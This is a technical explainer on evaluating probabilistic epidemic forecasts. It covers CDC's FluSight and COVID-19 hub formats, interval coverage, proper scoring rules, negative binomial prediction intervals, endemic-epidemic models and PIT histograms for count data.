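# Scoring and calibrating probabilistic epidemic forecasts: quantile models, pinball loss and negative binomial intervals

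## Weekly counts, prediction intervals and calibration

Epidemic forecasts estimate how many people will catch an infectious disease, go to hospital with it or die of it, usually over the next one to four weeks. Hospitals use them to plan staffing, buy supplies and schedule elective surgery, according to *Behind the Model*, an overview by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Because future counts are uncertain, forecasters publish a best guess and a range, along with the probability that the range will contain the real count. Once the real count is known, anyone can check whether it fell inside the range.

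CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026), updated on October 16, predicted about 3,600 new US hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 for the week ending October 24, with a range of 2,500 to 5,800. The 3,600 is the median, so the count should be as likely to land above it as below. The range is evidently a 95% prediction interval, since CDC states that level for a companion forecast of emergency department visits and prints the admissions range in the same form. That leaves one chance in 40 of a count below 2,500 and one in 40 of a count above 5,800. Hospitals had so far reported 3,800 admissions for the week ending October 10. The median implied a small decline from there, but the interval ran from a fall of about a third to a rise of about half.

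A single outcome is weak evidence about a claim like this. On November 11, 2026, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) gave a range of 8,300 to 34,400 flu admissions for the week ending November 28. The count was 17,955, according to Endemicity's *Influenza* (2026), a page that republishes CDC's hospital data. That is well inside the range, but a range whose top is four times its bottom is easy to hit. A year earlier, CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) had given a range of 5,400 to 26,800 for the week ending December 27. That week was the peak of the season, with more than 40,000 admissions, according to CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026). CDC gives no probability for these ranges, but even a sound 95% interval misses one time in twenty, so neither the hit nor the miss settles how far to trust the next forecast. Judging that requires many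 forecasts made in the same way.

### The weekly forecasting task

Two forecast hubs, FluSight for influenza and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, collect forecasts from many teams each week in one format and score them. CDC has run FluSight every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21, and has supported the COVID-19 Forecast Hub since March 2020. CDC combines the models into a single forecast, called an ensemble, which is what the public sees. The flu forecast of November 11 drew on 46 models from 36 groups, and the COVID-19 admissions forecast of October drew on 13 models from 12 groups.

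The quantity to forecast is the number of new admissions with a laboratory-confirmed infection in one week, as hospitals report it to CDC's National Healthcare Safety Network. Teams may submit forecasts for each of the 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the nation as a whole. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026*, the rulebook for that season, sets the timetable. Submissions close at 11 p.m. Eastern time each Wednesday. The Saturday that follows is the reference date, and it ends the current epidemiological week, which runs from Sunday to Saturday. Teams forecast that week (horizon 0) and the three after it (horizons 1, 2 and 3), so that

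target date = reference date + 7 days × horizon.

The flu forecast of Wednesday, November 11, 2026, had a reference date of November 14, so the week ending November 28 was horizon 2. Even horizon 0 is a forecast, because the newest data available on Wednesday end on the previous Saturday. Horizon 2 is therefore three weeks beyond the data, and horizon 3 is four. The COVID-19 task has the same horizons and Wednesday deadline. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecast Hub* explains that the agency changed its earlier rules to align the two projects.

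For each location and horizon, a team submits 23 quantiles of its predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible value of the future count. The quantile at level τ is the smallest y for which F(y) is at least τ, where F(y) is the probability that the count will be y or lower. If the 0.9 quantile is 500 admissions, the count should be 500 or fewer about nine times in ten.

*Flusion* (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which describes the top-scoring FluSight model of 2023/24, sets out the format. The 23 quantile levels are 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, 0.975 and 0.99. The 0.5 quantile is the median, and the other 22 form 11 central prediction intervals, each bounded by two quantiles whose levels are equally far from 0.5. The intervals are 10% to 90% in steps of 10%, then 95% and 98%. For example, the 50% interval runs from the 0.25 to the 0.75 quantile,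 the 95% interval from 0.025 to 0.975, and the 98% interval from 0.01 to 0.99. A team that covers all 53 locations and all 4 horizons submits 53 × 4 × 23 = 4,876 numbers a week.

Because counts are whole numbers, a 50% prediction interval for a small state can have a probability well above 50%. Suppose a forecast gives probability 0.60 to no admissions, 0.25 to one, 0.10 to two and 0.05 to three. The 0.25 quantile is 0 and the 0.75 quantile is 1, so the 50% interval runs from 0 to 1 and has a probability of 85%. No range of whole numbers has a probability of exactly 50% under this forecast, so finding that such intervals contain 85% of outcomes does not show that the forecaster is underconfident.

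### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

The most direct check on a set of intervals is their coverage, the share that contained the outcome. With n past forecasts, lower ends l, upper ends u and outcomes y,

coverage = (number of forecasts with l ≤ y ≤ u) / n.

Analysts compare the share of outcomes that fall inside the prediction intervals with the nominal level, the share the forecaster stated in advance. If 95% intervals contain 80% of outcomes, they are too narrow and the forecaster is overconfident. If 50% intervals contain 70%, they are too wide and the forecaster is underconfident, unless the excess arises only because counts are whole numbers and the intervals can't match the nominal level exactly.

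Calibration is broader than coverage. It means that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies at every level and on both sides. A badly calibrated forecast can still have perfect interval coverage. For example, if 50% intervals contain exactly half of all outcomes but every miss is above the upper end, the forecasts are systematically too low. Checking single quantiles reveals this bias, because only half of the outcomes fall at or below the 0.75 quantile instead of three quarters. For this reason, Ray and colleagues examine one-sided coverage of individual quantiles as well as coverage of the 50% and 95% intervals.

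Average coverage can also hide when the misses happen. Suppose nine weeks in ten are quiet, and a model's 95% intervals cover 99% of outcomes in those weeks but only 59% in the rest, when the epidemic is turning. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%, but the intervals fail in the weeks when hospitals most need them. These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic. In its review of 2025–26, CDC found that the ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals both missed the rise in admissions in late December and the fall in mid-January.

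A cruder method gets coverage right without any knowledge of the epidemic. In 19 weeks out of 20, it forecasts between zero and ten million admissions. In the remaining week, it forecasts exactly three admissions for the whole of Texas in January. The wide intervals always contain the outcome and the narrow one almost never does, so coverage comes to 95%. Submitting the same range every week of the year, from a very low historical count to a very high one, would also cover about 95% of outcomes over enough ordinary seasons, but no hospital could plan with it.

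These forecasts lack sharpness, which is how narrow the predictive distribution is, regardless of the outcome. Unlike coverage, sharpness can be measured on the day a forecast is published. For the week ending December 12, 2026, CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) gives a range of 10,900 to 41,400 flu admissions, the top nearly four times the bottom. For the October COVID-19 forecast, the ratio was 2.3. The COVID-19 forecast is sharper relative to the size of the count, but that alone does not make it better. Flu admissions were climbing while COVID-19 admissions were drifting down, so the wider flu range may have reflected the real uncertainty. Sharpness is valuable only in a calibrated forecast, and among equally well calibrated forecasts, the narrower one is more useful.

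### Proper scoring rules

To rank forecasts, a hub needs one number that takes account of both properties, and the choice of number affects what forecasters submit. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. Suppose a forecaster really believes the distribution G but is free to report some other distribution F. The rule is proper if, taking the average over outcomes drawn from G, no report F earns a lower penalty than G itself:

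expected penalty for reporting G ≤ expected penalty for reporting F, for every F.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster's expected penalty is lowest only when they report the distribution they believe. Under any proper rule, a forecaster who wants a low expected penalty has no reason to report a different one.

Some natural-looking rules fail this test. One such rule penalizes a forecast probability p that admissions in a state will rise next week by its distance from the outcome, counted as 1 for a rise and 0 for no rise. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and reports 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Reporting p = 1 lowers the expected penalty to 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Claiming certainty would also lower it for any other belief between 50% and 100%, so the rule encourages overconfidence. Squaring the distance removes this incentive. The honest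 report then has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, compared with 0.30 for claiming certainty, and calculus shows that 0.7 is the best possible report.

The hubs score quantiles with the weighted interval score, which averages asymmetric penalties called pinball losses. Each pinball loss has its lowest expected value at the true quantile, so the trick with Texas cannot improve a forecaster's expected score. The absurdly wide intervals incur a penalty for their width, and the absurdly narrow one for its distance from the outcome.

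Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts only in terms of expected penalty, though, and teams may have other goals. CDC ranked 39 flu models for 2025–26. A team that cares only about finishing first might rationally submit forecasts bolder than its actual beliefs, because a gamble that usually ends in 30th place sometimes ends in first. No standard scoring rule entirely removes that incentive.

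### One forecast in numbers

The following invented forecast, for weekly admissions in one state, is small enough to work through by hand, and it will serve for comparing scores and corrections later on. Its median is 100, its 50% interval runs from 85 to 118 and its 95% interval from 60 to 170. In the hub format these are five of the 23 quantiles:

| Quantile level | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.975 |
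|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 60 | 85 | 100 | 118 | 170 |

The intervals are lopsided. The 95% interval extends 70 above the median of 100 but only 40 below it. The ratios are nearly equal, since 170 is 1.7 times the median and the median is about 1.7 times 60. Epidemics grow and shrink by multiplication, so this shape is sensible for a forecast of counts.

The outcome is 140, which is 40 above the median, outside the 50% interval and inside the 95% interval. From the five quantiles, we can tell only that the forecast gave a count of 140 or more a probability between about 2.5% and 25%. This outcome alone doesn't show that the forecast was bad, because 22.5% of outcomes should fall between the 0.75 and 0.975 quantiles if the forecaster is well calibrated. A long run of outcomes in that band would suggest poor calibration.

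### Where the errors come from

The 140 may not be final, because published counts change as late reports arrive. When CDC gave the figure of 3,800 COVID-19 admissions "so far reported", fewer than 80% of US hospitals had sent complete data for that week. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes a German forecasting hub in which every indicator was subject to later revision.

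Even with perfect data, a forecast can miss for three reasons. The first is chance variation in the counts. If the expected number of weekly admissions were known to be exactly 100, and patients fell ill independently of one another, the count would still vary, falling between about 80 and 120 in 95% of weeks. The example's interval of 60 to 170 is far wider, so most of its width must come from other sources of uncertainty.

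Some forecast uncertainty comes from uncertain parameters. A forecaster may have the right kind of model and still not know how fast the epidemic is growing. From a last reported count of 100, growth of 10% a week leads to 146 admissions at horizon 3, four weeks past the data, while growth of 20% leads to 207. The two rates can be hard to tell apart in a noisy series, and the gap between the projected counts widens with every week of horizon.

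The remaining source is a wrong model of the epidemic's course, and it is the hardest to include in an interval. A model that extends the current trend cannot predict the peak, and one that ignores a new variant will misjudge the resulting wave. Schienle reports that many models in the German hub predicted curves that were too flat and peaked too early. For hospitalizations with severe respiratory infections, they predicted the peak in late January instead of mid-February. Combining models helps only where their mistakes differ. CDC warns that if all the models make similar assumptions about how easily the virus spreads, the ensemble will have the same bias.

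## Negative binomial intervals: forecasting from a count distribution

The simplest way to put an interval around an expected count is to treat the count as Poisson. A Poisson distribution describes events that happen independently of one another at a constant rate. If the mean is μ, the probability of exactly y events is

P(Y = y) = e^(−μ) μ^y / y!

and the variance is also μ. Once the mean is set, so is the width of every interval, and for large counts the intervals are very narrow. A Poisson distribution with mean 3,600, the median of CDC's October COVID-19 forecast, has a standard deviation of √3,600 = 60. Its 95% interval would run only from about 3,480 to 3,720, against CDC's 2,500 to 5,800.

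Disease counts vary far more than that. One infection leads to others, so cases come in clusters, and the underlying rate shifts with weather, school holidays, behavior and the speed of reporting. *A spatiotemporal negative binomial model with dynamic dispersion* (Silva, Piancastelli and Barreto-Souza, 2026) examined monthly tuberculosis notifications in the Brazilian state of São Paulo from 2001 to 2024. In the area around the state capital, the mean was 699 and the variance 8,110, nearly 12 times as large. In Dracena, a small inland area, the mean was 7 and the variance 27. These ratios overstate the noise a forecaster faces, because part of the variance over 24 years comes from slow changes that a good model can follow. But even when the researchers fitted a Poisson model that followed recent counts, its 95% intervals were far too narrow.

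### A Poisson count with a varying rate

The usual remedy is to let the Poisson rate itself vary. *Trial design considerations in the face of overdispersion and time-varying event rates* (2026), on asthma trials, motivates this with patients whose event rates are similar but not identical. For the weekly admissions of one state, the rate differs from week to week instead. Suppose the rate θ follows a gamma distribution, a right-skewed distribution over positive numbers, with mean μ and shape k:

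g(θ) = (k/μ)^k θ^(k−1) e^(−kθ/μ) / Γ(k)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The variance of the rate is μ²/k, so its standard deviation is 1/√k times the mean. With k = 10, the standard deviation is about 32% of the mean.

Averaging the Poisson probability over all possible rates gives

P(Y = y) = ∫ [e^(−θ) θ^y / y!] g(θ) dθ = (k/μ)^k / [y! Γ(k)] × ∫ θ^(y+k−1) e^(−θ(1+k/μ)) dθ

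The last integral has a standard solution, Γ(y+k) / (1+k/μ)^(y+k). Substituting it and collecting terms gives the negative binomial distribution:

P(Y = y) = Γ(y+k) / [y! Γ(k)] × [k/(k+μ)]^k × [μ/(k+μ)]^y

The mean is still μ. The variance is the average Poisson variance plus the variance of the rate:

Var(Y) = μ + μ²/k

As k grows, the second term vanishes and the distribution becomes Poisson. Some authors write r or φ for the size parameter k, while others report its inverse, 1/k, as the "overdispersion". A large value can therefore mean a narrow distribution or a wide one, depending on the paper.

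The negative binomial also has a version whose variance grows in proportion to the mean. *Rapid and accurate mosquito abundance forecasting with Aedes-AI neural networks* (2024) uses it for intervals around weekly trap counts. This version follows the older definition of the distribution, which counts failures before the nth success when each trial succeeds with probability p, so a mean of μ gives a variance of μ/p. The researchers estimate p from past trap data and take μ from a neural network's forecast, so doubling the forecast doubles the variance.

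The two versions can be identical at any single mean and differ only when the mean changes. Suppose both have a variance of 1,100 at a mean of 100. If the mean grows tenfold, the standard deviation is 318 under μ + μ²/k but only 105 when the variance is proportional to the mean. The quadratic form is usually safer for epidemics, because an error in the growth rate changes the count by a percentage rather than a fixed number of cases.

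### How k sets the width

With μ = 100 and k = 10, the variance is 100 + 100²/10 = 1,100, so the standard deviation is 33, compared with 10 for the Poisson. The ends of the exact 95% interval are the counts at which the cumulative probability first reaches 0.025 and 0.975. The cumulative probability is 0.0224 at 44 and 0.0252 at 45, so the lower end is 45. It is 0.9740 at 173 and 0.9752 at 174, so the upper end is 174. The interval is therefore 45 to 174, while the Poisson interval is 81 to 120.

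The same calculation for other values of k, always with a mean of 100, gives:

| k | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson (k infinite) | 10 | 81 to 120 |
| 100 | 14 | 74 to 129 |
| 10 | 33 | 45 to 174 |
| 5 | 46 | 31 to 207 |
| 2 | 71 | 11 to 280 |
| 1 | 100 | 2 to 370 |

The outcome in the previous section's invented forecast was 140. Under a Poisson distribution with mean 100, the probability of a count of 140 or more is about one in 11,000. Under a negative binomial with the same mean and k = 10, it is about one in eight. An analyst who used the Poisson would therefore mistake a fairly high weekly count for an extraordinary one.

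The choice of k matters most when counts are large. The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is √(1/μ + 1/k). At a mean of 2, with k = 10, the Poisson term 1/μ dominates and k adds little to the spread. At a mean of several thousand, 1/μ is negligible and k determines nearly the whole width. The top of the 95% interval in the October COVID-19 forecast is 2.3 times the bottom, which requires a k a little above 20.

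### The endemic-epidemic model

To forecast with a negative binomial, we also need a mean for each future week. Held, Paul and colleagues have developed a widely used way to get one since 2005, the endemic-epidemic model. Its software is the function hhh4 in the R package surveillance, and *Spatio-Temporal Analysis of Epidemic Phenomena Using the R Package surveillance* (2014) sets out the general form. Given the past, the count in district i and week t is negative binomial with mean

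μᵢₜ = eᵢₜ νᵢₜ + λᵢₜ Yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + φᵢₜ Σ wⱼᵢ Yⱼ,ₜ₋₁

The sum runs over all districts j other than i. The first term is the endemic component, which covers cases that earlier counts don't explain and is usually proportional to the district's population eᵢₜ. The second term represents cases that result from last week's cases in the same district. The third represents spillover from other districts, with the weight wⱼᵢ measuring how strongly district j affects district i. The logarithms of ν, λ and φ can each depend on the season, through sine and cosine waves, and on covariates such as vaccination coverage. For a single series, the equation reduces to μₜ = ν + λYₜ₋₁. *Spatio-Temporal Analysis of Surveillance Data* (2017) interprets the epidemic part as a branching process, in which each case produces new cases, and the endemic part as immigration.

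Models that use only last week's count are poorly suited to diseases that take longer than a week to pass from person to person. Bracher and Held (2019), in *Endemic-epidemic models with discrete-time serial interval distributions for infectious disease prediction*, instead used a weighted average of the counts from several past weeks. This clearly improved the fit for dengue in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where symptoms start about 15 to 17 days apart from one case to the next.

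Analysts estimate k together with the other parameters by maximum likelihood. They choose the values that make the observed counts most probable by maximizing the sum of log P(Yₜ = yₜ) over all weeks and districts. A rougher estimate of 1/k is the average of [(y − μ)² − μ] / μ². If μ is 100 cases a week and the squared errors average 1,100, then 1/k is about (1,100 − 100)/10,000 = 0.1, and k is about 10. For a given μ, k is smaller when the model's past errors exceeded Poisson noise by more.

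So k depends on the model as much as on the disease. *Spatio-Temporal Analysis of Epidemic Phenomena Using the R Package surveillance* fits models to weekly measles counts from 17 districts of Lower Saxony for 2001 and 2002. In the basic model, 1/k was 2.01 (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.57), so k was about 0.5. The model's Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters and is better when lower, was 1,957, against 2,479 for the Poisson version. Adding vaccination coverage, longer-range spread and differences between districts reduced 1/k to 0.98, because the model then left less of the variation in the same data unexplained.

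One week ahead, the forecast is the negative binomial with the fitted mean and k. Further ahead, the mean depends on counts that have not yet been observed, and the predictive distribution no longer has a standard form. Bracher and Held therefore simulate the weeks in between. They draw a count for next week, insert it into the equation for the mean, draw the following week's count using that new mean, and continue to the week before the target. They repeat this 1,000 times and average the resulting negative binomial distributions for the target week. Quantiles of the averaged distribution give the intervals.

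The mean and variance do have exact formulas, which makes it easy to see how fast the uncertainty grows. Let ν = 10, λ = 0.9 and k = 10, and let the latest count be 100, so that the expected count stays at 100 in every future week. If V is the variance of the forecast for one week, the variance for the next is

100 + (100² + λ²V)/10 + λ²V

Starting from 1,100, this gives standard deviations of 33, 46, 54 and 61 for one to four weeks ahead, so the forecast nearly doubles in width while its center stays the same.

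Forecasters can also use simulated paths to predict features of an epidemic's shape, such as when it will peak. Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, simulated four Swiss influenza seasons from early December, 30 weeks ahead, and recorded the peak week of each path. The median peak was always in week 5 of the new year, with a 95% interval from week 2 to week 16. The actual peaks came in weeks 6, 8, 6 and 6.

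### What a plug-in interval leaves out

Bracher and Held use what they call plug-in forecasts, which are computed as if the estimated parameters were the true ones. The resulting interval accounts for chance variation in future counts, but not for possible errors in the estimated parameters or the model.

Errors in k change the interval's coverage. If an analyst estimates k = 10 and the true value is 5, the interval of 45 to 174 contains only 85% of outcomes. An error that large is possible even with a fair amount of data. In the measles example, which used two years of weekly counts from 17 districts, the upper confidence limit for k was almost 1.8 times the lower one.

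Errors in other parameters, such as λ, compound with the horizon, as errors in the growth rate do. A plug-in forecast ignores this uncertainty because it uses a single value for each parameter. Bayesian methods account for it by drawing a set of plausible parameter values for each simulated path. In a simulation study of measles models, *Estimating efficacy of measles supplementary immunization activities via discrete-time modeling* (2020) compares plugging in an estimated reporting rate with carrying its uncertainty forward. Carrying the uncertainty forward widened the predictive intervals in every scenario, and widened them most where the reporting rate was least certain.

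This extra step isn't always worthwhile. In *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England*, Overton, Abbott and colleagues (2023) estimated how many cases had occurred but not yet reached the database. They fixed the distribution of reporting delays at its central estimate, found that their nowcasts were still well calibrated, and judged that including more uncertainty would add little. But they could estimate the delays from thousands of individual records, far more data than a forecaster has when estimating growth from six weekly counts.

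The size parameter k may also change as an epidemic rises and falls. *Time-Varying Dispersion Integer-Valued GARCH Models* (2022) compares a constant k with a changing one for weekly measles counts in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany, from 2001 to 2013. The model with a changing k had the lower (better) information criterion, 2,671 against 2,797, and its k rose with the previous week's count. With a constant k, too many outcomes fell near the middle of the predictive distribution, so the intervals were generally too wide. If k rose in exact proportion to the mean, the variance μ + μ²/k would also be proportional to the mean. These data therefore seem to lie between the negative binomial with constant k and the version with variance proportional to the mean.

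In the Brazilian tuberculosis data, Silva and colleagues also found that k drifted when they estimated it over successive 24-month windows. Their model with a changing k gave 95% intervals that contained close to 95% of the counts in all four areas they plotted. This is weaker support for a changing k than it looks, because they checked coverage on the same data they had used to fit the model, and none of the alternatives was an otherwise identical model with a constant k. Many analysts keep k constant for convenience. *Bayesian Segmentation Modeling of Epidemic Growth* (2023) divides an epidemic into phases with different growth parameters but uses one dispersion parameter for all of them, "for ease of estimation".

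A wrong trend lowers coverage more. If the true mean is 150 instead of 100, with k still 10, the interval of 45 to 174 contains only 72% of outcomes. The fitted k partly accounts for such errors because it reflects the model's past one-week errors, including those at turning points. But the simulation draws each week's error independently, so high and low errors partly cancel along a path. When a model extends growth past the peak, its forecasts are too high week after week. This may be one reason plug-in forecasts can be well calibrated at one week and worse at four, as Bracher and Held found for dengue.

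Forecasts can also miss in many places at once. The endemic-epidemic model treats districts as independent given the past, which implies that their errors largely cancel in a national total. For 47 regions that each have a mean of 100 and k = 10, the total has a mean of 4,700 and a standard deviation of about 230 if the regions vary independently, but about 1,490 if they all share the same randomly varying rate. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (Huang, 2026) applied a neural model with the same independence assumption to Japan's 47 prefectures, and its 95% intervals for national totals contained the outcome in only 81% to 92% of weeks.

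### Observation noise in mechanistic models

Mechanistic models start from how a disease spreads. In the common SEIR model, people move from susceptible to exposed (infected but not yet infectious), then to infectious, then to recovered. Solving the model's equations gives a smooth curve of expected infections or deaths, but real reports scatter around it. Modelers therefore add an observation layer, a probability distribution for the reported count with the curve as its mean. *Refining Epidemiological Forecasts with Simple Scoring Rules* (2021) uses a negative binomial distribution for the daily number of UK deaths with COVID-19 on the death certificate, with the transmission model's prediction as the mean.

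Because k accounts for whatever variation the curve misses, two models of the same epidemic can have different values of k. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025) combines an SEIR model with a Hawkes model, in which each case temporarily raises the rate of new ones, and gives each model its own dispersion. Bayesian modelers also need a prior for k, a distribution of plausible values before seeing the data. For COVID-19 hospitalizations in Switzerland, *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) places the prior on 1/√k, a natural scale because it is the relative standard deviation of the underlying rate.

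To make a complete forecast from such a model, the modeler draws parameter values, runs the epidemic forward, and then draws a reported count around the resulting curve. Without the last step, the interval describes only where the curve may lie, and the published count can easily fall outside it. Karami, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting*, omitted this step from their frequentist intervals. They generated many artificial datasets with normally distributed noise, re-estimated the parameters on each, solved the equations again, and took the middle 95% of the curves as the prediction interval. Such an interval includes parameter uncertainty but leaves out observation noise, the reverse of a plug-in interval. It shrinks toward zero width as data accumulate and the parameters become more certain, even though the counts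 remain as noisy as before.

*A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested two ways of forecasting one to four weeks ahead from the same age-structured epidemic model. One was a physics-informed neural network, which is trained with a penalty for departing from the epidemic equations and then serves as a fast substitute for solving them. The other was a conventional mechanistic model that simulates infections and recoveries as random events. The researchers created two synthetic epidemics, with basic reproduction numbers (the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible) of 1.5 and 2.0, and added negative binomial noise with k = 100. They also used weekly deaths from London's first COVID-19 wave.

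Neither approach included observation noise in its forecasts. The network's intervals reflected only uncertainty about the parameters, while those of the mechanistic model also reflected chance in transmission. The baseline repeats the last observed value. Coverage over all four horizons was as follows:

| Data | Interval | Neural network | Mechanistic model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, reproduction number 1.5 | 50% | 34% | 81% | 33% |
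| | 90% | 55% | 100% | 58% |
| Synthetic, reproduction number 2.0 | 50% | 21% | 96% | 41% |
| | 90% | 32% | 100% | 59% |
| London deaths | 50% | 8% | 18% | 62% |
| | 90% | 39% | 44% | 79% |

On the synthetic data, the network was badly overconfident even though its median forecasts were good, with average errors 77% and 87% below the baseline's. Its intervals may have been too narrow because they left out observation noise. With k = 100, counts scatter around the true curve with a standard deviation of at least 10% of the expected count, so a narrow band around even a perfect curve will miss many of them. The fitting method may have added to the overconfidence. Rama and colleagues estimated the network's parameters as if the counts were Poisson, which implies a standard deviation of 100 for an expected count of 10,000. The noise they had added makes it about 1,000. Treating the data as ten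 times more precise than they are makes the parameters look too certain. Rama and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

The mechanistic model's 90% intervals were instead too wide. They contained every synthetic observation even though they left out observation noise, which would have widened them further. Intervals that omit one source of uncertainty can still be too wide if the others are too large. The calibration method may be responsible, since it keeps any parameter values whose simulated epidemics fall within a set tolerance of the data, and a loose tolerance leaves a wide range of values.

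In London both approaches were overconfident, and their average errors were 2.5 and 3.6 times the baseline's. These results come from 66 overlapping forecasts of a single wave, and neither model included information about lockdown or other changes in behavior. Rama and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to misplaced curves rather than narrow intervals. During the rise and around the peak, both approaches overestimated deaths three and four weeks ahead by a factor of about four to seven. A negative binomial observation layer could not have corrected this at any ordinary value of k. For example, with a mean of 100 and k = 5, the 95% interval starts at 31, so an outcome of 25, a quarter of the forecast, would still fall outside it.

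## Testing whether count forecasts are calibrated, 2009 to 2019

The London forecasts missed by such wide margins that the problem was obvious without a formal test, but most miscalibration is harder to see. If a model's 95% intervals contain 17 of 20 outcomes, the model may be poor or the extra misses may be bad luck. Statisticians already had methods for distinguishing the two in forecasts of continuous quantities such as wind speed. Between 2009 and 2019, they adapted these methods to counts and began applying them to epidemics.

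### The probability integral transform

Interval coverage uses only two points of a predictive distribution. The probability integral transform, or PIT, uses all of it. It is the predictive distribution function evaluated at the outcome,

u = F(y)

so a PIT of 0.9 means that the forecast gave a probability of 90% to a value as low as the actual one or lower. For a continuous quantity, the PIT of a calibrated forecast is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The outcome Y falls at or below the 0.9 quantile with probability 0.9, and those are exactly the cases in which F(Y) is at most 0.9. The same is true at every other level, so

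P(F(Y) ≤ u) = u for every u between 0 and 1

which defines a uniform distribution. An analyst can therefore pool PIT values from forecasts with very different means and widths and plot them in a single histogram, which should be roughly flat.

This argument fails for counts because F rises in jumps. A Poisson forecast with a mean of 0.5, as for a rare disease in a small district, gives probabilities of 60.7% to no cases, 30.3% to one and 7.6% to two, so F is 0.607 at 0, 0.910 at 1 and 0.986 at 2. No outcome can have a PIT below 0.607, so even a perfect forecast leaves more than half of the histogram empty.

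The randomised PIT fills the gaps by placing each outcome at a random point within its jump. With v drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and F(−1) = 0,

u = F(y − 1) + v [F(y) − F(y − 1)]

A count of 0 gets a random value between 0 and 0.607, and a count of 1 gets one between 0.607 and 0.910. If the forecast is right, 60.7% of outcomes are spread evenly over the lowest 60.7% of the range, 30.3% over the next 30.3%, and so on, so the whole distribution is uniform again. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), which describes the scoringutils package, prints this formula with F(y) as the starting point, evidently a misprint because u could then exceed 1.

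Randomising has the drawback that two analysts can draw different histograms from the same data. Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009), in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*, proposed a version without randomness. Instead of drawing one point in the jump, it spreads each outcome evenly over the whole jump. An outcome y then contributes the distribution function

G(u) = [u − F(y − 1)] / [F(y) − F(y − 1)] for u between F(y − 1) and F(y)

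with G(u) = 0 below that range and 1 above it. Averaging G over all forecasts gives Ḡ, and the histogram bar from a to b has the height Ḡ(b) − Ḡ(a). With ten bars and the Poisson forecast above, a single case adds 0.31 to the bar from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.33 to each of the next two and 0.03 to the last.

### Reading the histogram

A U-shaped PIT histogram means that too many outcomes lie in the tails of their forecasts, usually because the intervals are too narrow. A hump in the middle means that the intervals are too wide. If the bars slope down from left to right, outcomes tend to be low relative to their predictive distributions, so the forecasts are too high. An upward slope means that the forecasts are too low. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) reverse the labels for the two slopes in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, but a PIT value near 0 can only come from an outcome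 that was low for its forecast.

A U-shaped histogram can have several causes. It also appears when a model's forecasts are too high in some weeks and too low in others, even if the intervals would be wide enough if they were centered correctly. Widening them would flatten the histogram without correcting the centers.

Bracher and colleagues plot histograms for two models from the 2016–17 FluSight season, a seasonal time-series model called SARIMA and a kernel method called KCDE, and both histograms have humps. One week ahead, SARIMA's 80% intervals contained 88% of outcomes, and KCDE's contained all of them. The exact PIT is unavailable for forecasts that consist only of quantiles, but an analyst can still count each outcome in the bar for the two quantiles it fell between. If a small count equals a reported quantile, Bracher and colleagues suggest giving half of it to the bar on each side.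 If it equals two quantiles, the three bars get a quarter, a half and a quarter.

A forecast can have a good histogram and still be inaccurate. Held and Meyer compared one-week-ahead forecasts of influenza-like illness in Switzerland over 213 weeks. The endemic-epidemic model had the best scores, but its histogram had a peak in the first bar, a sign of bias or of intervals that were too narrow. Prophet, a general forecasting tool from Facebook, had no such peak, but its typical error was 5,614 cases, compared with 1,769 for the endemic-epidemic model, and it scored about as badly as a simple historical average.

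### How whole numbers inflate coverage

Intervals for small counts cover more than their nominal level because of the same jumps. Under the Poisson forecast with mean 0.5, the nominal 50% interval runs from 0 to 1 and covers 91% of outcomes if the forecast is correct. The excess cannot exceed the combined probability of the two end points, so it shrinks as counts grow. With a negative binomial mean of 100 and k = 10, no single count has a probability above 1.4%, so the excess is below 3 percentage points.

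For sparse data, the fair comparison is between an interval's actual coverage and the probability the model gives it. Huang makes this comparison for one-week-ahead forecasts of weekly syphilis counts in Japanese prefectures. The nominal 50% intervals were slightly too narrow, since they contained 78.1% of outcomes and the model gave them an average probability of 79.1%. Compared with the nominal 50%, the same coverage looks like extreme underconfidence.

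When only the quantiles are available, analysts need a rule for outcomes that exactly equal a quantile. *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (2026) counts half of these ties as below the quantile. In the Poisson example, this works well for the 0.75 quantile, which is 1, because the 60.7% of outcomes at 0 plus half of the 30.3% at 1 makes 75.8%. It fails for the median, which is 0, because no outcomes are below 0 and half of 60.7% is only 30.3%, not 50%. A perfect forecast therefore appears badly biased. The asylum forecasts also showed larger deviations at their lower quantiles.

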